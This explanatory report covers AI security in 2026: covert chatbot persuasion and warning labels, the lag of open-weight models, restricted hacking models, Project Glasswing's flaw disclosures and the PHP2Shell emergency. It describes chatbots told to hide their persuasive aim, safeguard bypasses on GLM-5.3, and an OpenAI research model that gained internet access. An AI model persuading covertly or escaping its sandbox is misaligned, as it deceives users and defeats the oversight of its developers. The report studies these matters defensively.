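People in these experiments had agreed to a conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied a chatbot that 3,160 people used for their own purposes, though the researchers paid them to use it often. For eight weeks, some had a version that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever it could do so naturally. This moved opinion by 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, too little to distinguish from zero, though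 a more sensitive scale showed a small effect. A single openly persuasive conversation moved opinion by 21 points.

The covert chatbot had few chances to make its argument. It raised the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the argument, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics. Lack of opportunity only partly explains the chatbot's limited effect, because people whose habits gave it more than twice as many chances were no more persuaded. A passing remark is probably less persuasive than a sustained argument. Users also rated this chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

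These results are reassuring about the risk of a company quietly changing its chatbot's instructions. Velez and colleagues add that independent auditors could detect such changes by asking the chatbot the same questions over time and comparing the answers. They did not test a model that its developer had trained to persuade, and their results do not cover AI that contacts people first, as political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly now do by text message.

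### Warnings and training

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to tell users that they are dealing with AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether such notices protect people. In the experiment, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw no notice, another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including an order to hide its aim. The label made no difference, probably because at least 98% of people in every group knew they were talking to a machine. Seeing the instructions halved the chatbot's effect. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an American experiment in which labels on written messages also failed.

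A more general warning can also help protect people. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Some participants read a short notice that people can prompt AI models to persuade and that the models may present one side of an issue. Telling participants which side the chatbot would take added no detectable protection. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that points out manipulative tactics during the conversation.

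| Defence | Trial | Shift in opinion without it (points out of 100) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI-generated" label | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | 12.6 | None |
| Label plus the chatbot's instructions | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | 12.6 | 50% |
| Short warning before the conversation | Orchinik and Rand | 8.4 | 48% |
| Alerts during the conversation | *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* | 15.3 | 78% |

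The trials used different topics and chatbots, so the alerts may not be better than the warnings. Outside politics, warnings have done worse. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,800 people discussed a personal dispute with a chatbot that always took their side. Warnings about its flattery changed what they thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), only 35.1% of shoppers could identify the products a chatbot was promoting, even with a warning and labels. Perhaps a warning helps most when people already have a position to defend. Someone in a quarrel may be glad to hear they are right, and a shopper may not have a view yet.

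The effects of training could last longer than those of a notice on a screen. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied "inoculation", in which they expose people to weak versions of an argument or a manipulative tactic to teach them to resist stronger ones. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) cites a 2010 review of such experiments, in which the resistance extended to arguments that the training had not covered. It also describes a field experiment that showed 90-second lessons to about 5.4 million YouTube users, so training can evidently reach many people cheaply. But the 2010 review came long before chatbots that can answer each objection, and its results may not apply to them.

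The chatbot in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment had no information about which notice its users had seen. A real persuader could expect the warning and start by countering it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also suspect that people would get used to a notice they saw every day. A covert operation will not reveal its instructions, so a general warning or an independent alert is more promising against one.

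### From a successful test to protection

The DNA screening update, automated software repair and warnings about persuasive intent have all worked at least partly in tests. How well they protect people depends on who adopts them. Suppose companies handling 80% of DNA orders (an invented figure) install the update. A criminal who picked a supplier without regard to screening would face a 78% chance of detection (0.97 × 0.8), but one who looked for an unprotected supplier could avoid the updated screening. For software, suppose AI repairs 61% of the flaws in a program and half of the hospitals using it install the repairs in time. On average, the hospitals would have only about 31% of the flaws fixed in time.

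Evidence can also arrive too late to shape the defence. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr finished collecting their data on 31 July 2026, two days before the EU's rule took effect. Chatbot providers must now tell users that they are talking to an AI, which nearly all users seem to know already. The notice may still help against bots that pose as people, but it is close to a token measure against persuasion. A rule that made companies disclose a chatbot's purpose would be more likely to work, if someone checked that the disclosures were true.

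## How long restrictions on AI have held

Containment is meant to give people time to prepare defences such as DNA screening. Anthropic restricted a powerful hacking model in April 2026 while other developers kept working, and by December there was a record of how much time containment had provided.

### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

Limits on access lose most of their effect once anyone can download an equally capable model. Researchers therefore track the open-weight lag, the time that open-weight models take to match closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between the first day a publicly available closed model reached a given score on a common index and the day a developer published the weights of an open model with that score. When the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model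 matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. Several other flagship open models were two to six months behind when they came out.

The lag is shortest on the day an open model is released, then grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better one. By 3 December it had reached 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was then 177 days behind. Criminals can download the Chinese model as easily as the American one, so the shorter lag matters more to defenders.

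Other researchers use different yardsticks. The research group Epoch AI averages the gap on its own index of general ability, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists estimates of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) works from the length of the tasks that models can complete. Closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could, and the length they could handle was doubling every 5.5 months, which gives a lag of

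5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months.

The choice of test can affect the estimated lag of open models more than the method of calculation does. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, nine with public questions and eight with private ones, and finds a much longer lag on the private ones. This is probably because developers can train for questions they have seen, so the longer lag may be a better guide to performance on unfamiliar work.

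A single model can also lag by different amounts on different tasks. Z.ai, another Chinese company, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found its general ability similar to that of a model from December 2025, but its hacking ability similar to that of one from February 2026 (CAISI 2026). In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the same model lagged by four months on short hacking exercises and by nearly seven on a simulated attack on a company network. The simulated attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

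| Estimate | Ability compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General, best open model | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General, average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
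| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

For hacking, the lag seems to have shrunk from the six to ten months that AISI measured for open models released between January and September 2025. General ability shows no such trend, and *How far behind are open models?* puts the smallest gap in January 2025. Ee and Kraprayoon's estimate of eight months now looks too long for a hacking capability.

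Open models can also make a capability cheaper to use. One long attempt at AISI's network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's models and $46 with GLM-5.2. With V4-Pro, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, it cost $1.19, though V4-Pro did not get as far.

Raschka measures lags from a closed model's public release, and he notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The extra time before release helps defenders only if the laboratory warns them or lets them use the model.

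### Mythos Preview and the models that followed

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it gave early access only to selected organisations, which used the model defensively to find flaws in important software. Sceptics suspected the company of exaggerating the danger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and estimated that the model was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months.

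The jump was clearest in writing working attacks on known flaws. Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws, because earlier models were already good at this and companies were spending more on the search. Some sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well. Epoch AI attributed the similar scores partly to tests of an early version of Mythos Preview and partly to benchmarks where both models scored close to the maximum.

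| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview for selected defenders |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public with safeguards, and Mythos 5 to a restricted group |
| 12 June | Anthropic switches off both models after a US export-control directive |
| 16 June | Z.ai releases GLM-5.2 |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |
| 23 July | British and American evaluators report on Moonshot's Kimi K3 |
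| Mid-August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 but holds back the weights for two weeks |
| 29 September | Anthropic reports that models with similar abilities "have now arrived" |

According to an Anthropic statement quoted by Willison (2026), the June directive covered even the company's own foreign staff. The directive kept honest users out for nearly three weeks, but it did not apply to Z.ai, which released GLM-5.2 four days after the ban began.

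In late July, open-weight models still looked well behind the best closed ones. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes 41 tasks that required the model to exploit real flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. The best closed models took full control of the target in 20 of them on average, and Kimi K3 in none. Kimi K3 did complete an attack on a simulated network in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so this showed a threat to small, poorly protected organisations but not to a well-defended bank.

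That reassurance lasted about five weeks. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one hacking benchmark and trailed only those two on another (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). The first result means little because Epoch AI had already judged that benchmark close to its ceiling. The second is more informative because that benchmark, on which Kimi K3 had failed, still separated the best models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai gave selected security partners early access, then published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use them.

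GLM-5.3's weights came out about 143 days after Mythos Preview was announced, sooner than the trend would have suggested. If other closed developers had taken seven months to catch up, and open-weight developers another four to seven, an open equivalent would have arrived between March and June 2027.

It is uncertain whether GLM-5.3 fully matches Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, write for Anthropic that GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks without human help, as Mythos Preview could. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, write that the best open-weight model matches the top closed models from six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before October is mid-March to late April, so GLM-5.3 may match Mythos Preview or only the models just before it.

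The safeguards differ more clearly than the abilities. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. None of these techniques worked on the protected Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this comparison. But AISI, which sells no models, had also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier open models.

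For a defender, 143 days is a short time. If hospitals take three years on average to replace old equipment, the formula used earlier for early-access windows implies that about one in eight would finish within 143 days, and about one in eighty within Z.ai's two-week delay. A company that can fix and distribute its own software within weeks could do much more with the same head start.

### Removing hacking material from training

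A developer can try to make a model less dangerous before publishing its weights. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. In *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Constantin (2026) gives the results of the company's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
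| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but left about five sixths of its improvement over Kimi K3 in place. Much of the skill evidently came from elsewhere, probably from general training in programming, which the developer could not remove without ruining the product. A model that learns to understand and repair complicated code also learns much of what an attacker needs.

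Moonshot also started from an existing model. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with a lot of additional training, so the cuts probably could not remove what K3 had already learned. A developer that filtered its data from the beginning might get a larger reduction.

DeepSeek's open model scored higher on the same test, so attackers could avoid the reduction that Moonshot achieved by downloading DeepSeek's model instead. Data removal by one company delays attackers only briefly unless its competitors do the same, though it is still better than a refusal that users can easily remove. Moonshot's test covered only hacking, and a filter might work better for biology, where an attack may depend on specialised knowledge that ordinary customers rarely need.

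### What chip controls have limited

US export controls keep Chinese developers from buying the most advanced AI chips, which greatly limits their computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

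A fourteenfold difference between the largest sites has not caused a long lag in Chinese models' capabilities. The shortage of chips pushed Chinese companies to use them more efficiently. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) quotes Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, as saying that the shortage "forced us to focus on fundamental research and efficiency". Leaks may also have shortened the lag. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable and of having access to restricted Nvidia chips. If he is right, the lag is short partly because enforcement failed.

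Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be without the controls, so a three-month lag might be a success if there would otherwise have been none. The controls also limit how many copies of a model Chinese companies can run for customers or for their own research. Consistent with Toner's argument, the controls do little to stop a criminal from renting ordinary computing power to run GLM-5.3.

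### Slowing the frontier is a different task

Like Anthropic, whose 14-day wait and delay to its next model Lotz reported, OpenAI paused some of its work in 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its training, according to Axios. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now trains frontier models without a live internet connection. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model fell short in alignment tests. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

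These decisions gave OpenAI time to fix a specific weakness and kept a model it did not trust away from customers. That matters for loss of control because the danger can begin inside the company. The delays were too short, and involved too few developers, to slow progress at the frontier much. By December, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 led the index that Raschka uses.

A longer and wider pause might not give defenders a longer buffer. Suppose closed models will reach some dangerous ability in January and open-weight models in May, and every closed developer then pauses for three months.

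| Case | Closed models reach it | Open-weight models reach it | Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | January | May | 4 months |
| Pause, and open-weight developers depend on the leaders | April | August | 4 months |
| Pause, and open-weight developers progress independently | April | May | 1 month |

If open-weight developers depend on the leaders, the pause delays the danger by three months, which defenders can use for any preparation that does not require the new model. If open-weight developers progress independently, criminals get the capability as soon as they would have without the pause, and defenders lose three months in which they could have used the closed model to look for weaknesses. The lag between closed and open-weight models is therefore a poor measure of whether a slowdown is working, since it can shrink without criminals getting the capability any sooner.

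If Moonshot copied from Fable, it would be partly dependent on Anthropic. But Moonshot attributes K3.1 Pro's improvement to its own additional training, which a pause in California would not have stopped.

Restricting access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, instead leaves the first date unchanged and is meant to delay the second. A government could go further and ban the release of open weights. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A US ban would have had little effect on hackers, because the best open-weight models were Chinese.

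Either policy would need Chinese cooperation to work for long. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements. An incident channel could help either government warn the other about an AI system that escaped its developer's control, but none of these commitments would have stopped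 Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3.

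## How software defenders used their head start in 2026

Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, 143 days before anyone could download a model of roughly similar hacking ability. This head start is the fullest real test so far of Toner's adaptation buffer. Defenders knew what kind of attack to expect, and some of the world's largest software companies took part. Unlike the Y2K repairs, the effort produced public counts of what people found and fixed.

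### From a discovered flaw to a repaired computer

Anthropic calls the early-access programme Project Glasswing. In the first weeks, the company and about 50 partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software, according to Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them serious.

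The partners could repair their own products. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use for free and which often depend on volunteers. A flaw in one of these projects goes through five stages:

1. *Discovery.* A Claude model reports a candidate, meaning a crash or a suspected weakness.
2. *Checking.* One of six outside security firms reproduces the problem, judges how serious it is and writes a report. Anthropic skips this stage for some flaws, in part because some maintainers ask to receive everything.
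3. *Reporting.* The project's maintainer, the person in charge of its code, receives the report privately.
4. *Repair.* The maintainer decides whether the flaw is real, then writes and releases a patch.
5. *Installation.* Everyone who runs the software installs the patch.

By industry convention, whoever finds a software flaw keeps the details private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. The extra time matters because attackers can study a patch to learn what was wrong with the old version, so releasing one may briefly endanger anyone who doesn't install it quickly.

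### What the counts show

Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard that tracks the open-source flaws through these stages. Coopersmith (2026) recorded its figures for 22 May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, so they can be compared with those for 2 November, 164 days later.

| | 22 May | 2 November | Average increase per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 | 91 |
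| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 21 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 3 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 | 18 |

Work piled up at two stages, review and patching. By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009, or 94%. At least 28,000 others had not been reviewed by a firm or sent directly to a maintainer. Anthropic says that human review limits the pace of the work, and that it has yet to report many confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity. Maintainers then patched about one flaw for every seven new reports. At three patches a day, they would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if no more reports arrived.

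The comparison is approximate because the May total may include some duplicate reports. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that before the November update, the company stopped counting many reports that duplicated its other findings.

The backlog is also less dangerous than its size suggests, because maintainers dealt with the worst flaws first. By May they had patched 75 of about 530 flaws rated serious (14%), but only about 2% of the rest.

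In May, Anthropic said few flaws had been patched because most reports were still recent. That was still partly true in November. The company's public ledger listed 2,736 findings in early September, so nearly half of the 5,087 reports were probably less than ten weeks old. But even if all 629 patches were for the older flaws, maintainers had patched only about a quarter of those.

Anthropic also reports that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but that average evidently covers only flaws that were patched. If every report took two weeks, then at 21 reports a day only about 300 would be open at any time.

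By November, maintainers had patched 12% of the reported flaws. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, if both sides find all ten flaws in a program and maintainers patch that share, attackers can still use almost nine. The share should rise as maintainers reach the newer reports, but the defenders' head start ended in late August, when the weights of GLM-5.3 came out. By then, maintainers had patched at most 629 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported, and probably closer to 400.

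### Whether the findings mattered

Patrick Garrity, who tracks Project Glasswing for the security company VulnCheck, thinks the project's results look like "a staggering failure". VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes among the 37,966 findings, with only 15 of the fixes made since September. Garrity also found 442 entries credited to Anthropic in the public catalogue of known flaws, about 0.5% of the year's total, and attackers had exploited two of those 442 flaws.

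Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared these numbers with Anthropic's. The ledger marks 217 flaws as fixed, while maintainers have released patches for 629 in all. The larger figure is the better measure of repair, but it is still low, so Garrity's main complaint holds. Neither side is neutral, since VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and Anthropic sells the models that find them.

Garrity's reading of the duplicates is weaker. He takes the 1,654 findings the ledger marks as duplicates as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the flaws first. But Anthropic's glossary defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own, so the number is evidence of wasted effort instead. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, writes that Anthropic said in October it had sent maintainers nearly 5,000 unchecked reports.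 By 2 November, after removing duplicates and withdrawing some reports, it counted 3,225. So perhaps a third of the unchecked reports were repeats or mistakes.

Garrity thinks the findings are of little use to attackers, because only two of the flaws have been exploited. But a successful defence would also keep that number low, just as successful repairs before Y2K would have left few failures. Researchers could test the two explanations by checking how often attackers exploit equally serious flaws that Anthropic had no part in finding. Claude does seem to overrate the severity of the flaws it finds. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

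The public counts leave out most of what the partners did because, as Cornelißen notes, they don't include flaws that a company like Microsoft or Cisco quietly fixes in its own products. Anthropic reports that business customers outside the programme used an ordinary public model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, about 100 a day, compared with three a day in the open-source projects. Anthropic thinks this is mostly because the companies were fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. Outsiders cannot check how serious the 2,100 flaws were, but better AI cannot explain the thirtyfold difference, since the customers had the weaker model.

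Project Glasswing therefore probably did much more for Firefox users than for people who depend on a small open-source project. The programme was meant to protect important software, much of which is made by large companies. But those companies' products also contain open-source code, so a flaw that a volunteer has no time to fix can leave them exposed too.

### The maintainers' time

Maintainers were overloaded before Project Glasswing began. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), an official of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week. By March 2026, some were getting hundreds at once. Many of the reports came from people who had used an AI agent to search for bugs and could not answer questions about its findings.

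Anthropic's reports were better than these, but they still took time to check. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, and received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 described no vulnerability, six described minor ones and nine awaited a decision. In May, he had spent hours on five supposedly confirmed findings that yielded one minor flaw. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of less serious flaws only in public, because of what it calls an "avalanche" of reports. Other maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down.

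Reading security reports takes less work than repairing the flaws they describe. A maintainer of the image-processing program ImageMagick used to need 30 to 60 minutes to understand a report. Anthropic's 5,087 reports average seven or eight per project, so at that pace an average project's share would take less than a day to read. Projects with many reports need longer, and other people send reports too, but most of the delay must come from repair. A maintainer of Netty, which many companies use to build network services, says that finding flaws is no longer the bottleneck and that repair depends entirely on maintainers' limited time.

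Both maintainers took part in a pilot run by Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub, the largest host of open-source code. An AI model scanned six projects, GitHub's staff removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers confirmed each flaw by hand and proposed a fix. Wolf and Cochran (2026) report in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* that this process reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports. The hand checks took about two days per project, and by 15 November maintainers had fixed 55 of the flaws (商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026)). Cornelißen runs a similar but smaller service, KIberschutz, which checks every finding before reporting it.

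| Programme | Reports | Share fixed | What maintainers received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,087 in 680 projects | 12% | Mostly unchecked reports |
| GitHub and Microsoft | 99 in 6 projects | 56% | Checked reports with a proposed repair |
| KIberschutz | 120 in 15 projects | 80% | Checked reports with evidence |

The comparison is biased towards the smaller programmes, because GitHub chose projects that already received money from its security fund and each organisation reports its own success. The pilot produced 55 repairs, but only 14 had reached a released version, equal to 14% of the reports. Anthropic's dashboard counts only released repairs, and on that measure the pilot was barely ahead. The comparison still suggests that maintainers write repairs faster when somebody else has done the checking, but users had yet to get most of the benefit.

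Money could buy much more of this checking. At two days per project, one team of seven would need about six years to cover the 680 projects in Anthropic's count. Ten such teams would need about seven months and cost roughly $12 million, assuming each researcher costs $300,000 a year. That is a small sum for the companies involved. In June, OpenAI started a similar effort with the security company Trail of Bits. Under *Patch the Planet* (2026), engineers review AI findings before maintainers see them and help write the patches.

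A maintainer's judgement is harder to buy. AI can draft repairs cheaply, as DARPA's competition showed, but somebody who knows the code has to decide whether a repair will break something else. A newcomer may need months to learn a large project. The fastest way for money to help is probably to pay volunteers who already know the code to work on it full time, if they want to. The overload was already plain before April, and companies and governments could have started paying these volunteers then.

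### The PHP emergency of October 2026

On 21 October 2026, nearly 70% of websites needed an urgent update because of two flaws in PHP, the programming language they run on. Krebs (2026), in *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today*, reported that the flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, let an attacker take full control of a server. They had existed for decades, but exploiting them was close to the limit of what human researchers could do until AI made it much easier. Forlini (2026), in *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability that could take down 70% of the internet*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a key role in the discovery. OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Calif then worked privately with the PHP project on patches and a date for announcing them, but websites were not protected until the patches were installed.

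Poireault (2026) reported in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* that the vulnerabilities leaked a day before the patch was due. The PHP project told users that evening to prepare for an update, according to Greig (2026) in *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities*.

Security companies run decoy servers to see who attacks them. Each company sees only part of the traffic, so they disagree about when the attacks began. The earliest date, 17 October, comes from Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026). The times in the table are in Coordinated Universal Time and come mostly from OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) and GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026).

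| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 October, 21:03 | The PHP project reserves catalogue numbers for the two flaws |
| 17 October | First attempted attack, by Arghire's account |
| 20 October | The flaws leak, and the PHP project tells users to prepare |
| 20 October, 21:57 | OffSeq's decoys receive their first suspicious request |
| 21 October, 03:02 | Cloudflare starts filtering attacks on the websites it protects |
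| 21 October, 08:36 | GreyNoise records its first related traffic |
| 21 October, about 14:00 | The PHP project releases patches |
| 21 October, through the day | Governments and companies take websites offline |
| 26 October | The US cyber defence agency lists the flaws as exploited |
| 28 October, 05:14 | An attacker first breaks into one of GreyNoise's test servers |

Dutch and Finnish agencies were among those that closed their websites, and the Internet Archive also went offline. Greig counted hundreds of closed sites, while Scribner (2026), in *Black October*, mentioned dozens that were down briefly. The FBI, the National Security Agency and the prime minister of Japan urged people to update. Closing a site briefly is a modest defence, but it works even when the owner has no patch yet, provided people can do without the site for a day. A hospital, for example, can close its booking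 page more easily than its patient records system.

The PHP project had patches ready less than nine days after reserving the catalogue numbers, so repair was not the bottleneck this time. Installing the patches was a much larger job. The security company Palo Alto Networks found 22.6 million potentially vulnerable installations, some of them inside equipment that owners rarely think of as running a website, such as old home routers and storage devices. The project's first warning said that versions 8.1 and older no longer received updates, though patches for three older versions did follow.

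Early damage was small. Kovacs (2026), in *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge*, reported on 23 October that nobody had confirmed a successful break-in. Five days later, Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, described attacks in four countries that compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network linked to the US government. By then GreyNoise had recorded more than 209,000 attempts and only two successes, both by one attacker against its own test servers. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* also suggests that early damage was limited.

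Defenders were quick, but also lucky. In the second week, Adrian Sanabria, a security practitioner, wrote "We lucked out", then added "so far". None of the publicly available attack tools seemed to work, Sanabria wrote, because the flaws were so hard to exploit. Two security companies had working versions and kept them private.

Defenders had less time with an easier flaw. In July 2026 the security company Searchlight Cyber used an OpenAI model to find a way into WordPress, which hundreds of millions of websites use. The search took about ten hours and $25 of computing power. Working attacks began less than two days after the patch came out. A site owner who updates once a month would have been safe from PHP2Shell only by luck, and would probably have been exposed to the WordPress flaw for weeks.

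Owners are often slower than that. Two days before the emergency, Poireault's magazine reported a finding by the ratings agency Moody's that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch. OffSeq found that millions of servers remained vulnerable to PHP2Shell after the patches. The number of patches is also growing. Krebs reported in October that Microsoft had patched more than 1,400 flaws, and in May one release from Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. Better discovery therefore creates more work for owners, who have the least time to do it. They also have to judge which warnings can wait. Two days after the emergency patches, the PHP project announced a further risk that affected only unusual set-ups, and left the fix for a routine release (The Hacker News' *PHP Warns of Another Unpatched RCE Risk Two Days After Emergency PHP2Shell* (2026)).

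Hiring an engineer for every small organisation would help, but it is expensive and slow. Shared filters like Cloudflare's may be cheaper. Cloudflare began protecting a great many websites nearly 11 hours before the patches came out, without any action by their owners. Such filters can miss attacks, and they do not protect routers or firewalls outside the service, so owners still have to patch. But they give organisations that lack staff more time to do so. Hosting companies that update their customers' software automatically do something similar. Governments could protect schools and small hospitals better by paying for such shared services than by sending each one another warning.

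OpenAI said that, to its knowledge, AI had found the flaws before attackers did. If so, the emergency supports using the best models to look for flaws early, even though the head start was days rather than months. Had a criminal found PHP2Shell first, website owners might have had no warning, no filter and no patch. Arghire's date of 17 October leaves some doubt about how secret the flaws were, although a request to a decoy server may come from a researcher rather than a criminal.

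### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Such flaws cannot be repaired one program at a time. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They had told the US government first, and said there was no immediate threat to the public. The Record reported in December that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. According to the Financial Times, the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard that online finance relies on.

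A month earlier, AI agents at Google DeepMind, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in an older, weaker form of RSA, in work that took weeks. Three leading developers made such discoveries within about a month, which is a reason to doubt that others will need years.

Defenders have a great advantage over open-source maintainers because the repair already exists. The United States has adopted "post-quantum" standards, which mathematicians designed to withstand future quantum computers, and Anthropic and OpenAI say their findings do not affect these standards. Nearly all the remaining work is installing them. On 2 December the National Security Agency urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" the change, and both companies brought their own deadlines forward to the first half of 2027.

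That may be barely soon enough. If open-weight models matched the unreleased ones in three to seven months, that would happen between March and July 2027. The delay could be longer, since the lags measured so far start from a model's public release and mostly concern other skills. Secrecy also helps, though rivals know from the announcement that there is something to find. Most organisations will take longer than two AI companies with large security teams. If the change takes hospitals three years on average, the formula used earlier implies that about one in six will finish by the end of June 2027.

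Money can speed this up where old equipment needs replacing, and staff can find out which systems use the older algorithms, but neither can undo a theft that has already happened. A software patch stops later attacks, but an attacker who copies encrypted files today can keep them until it becomes possible to read them. The companies have not said whether the weaknesses affect encryption or only digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Until they do, a hospital with few engineers has good reason to start with the systems that send patients' records, because those records will still need to be private in twenty years.

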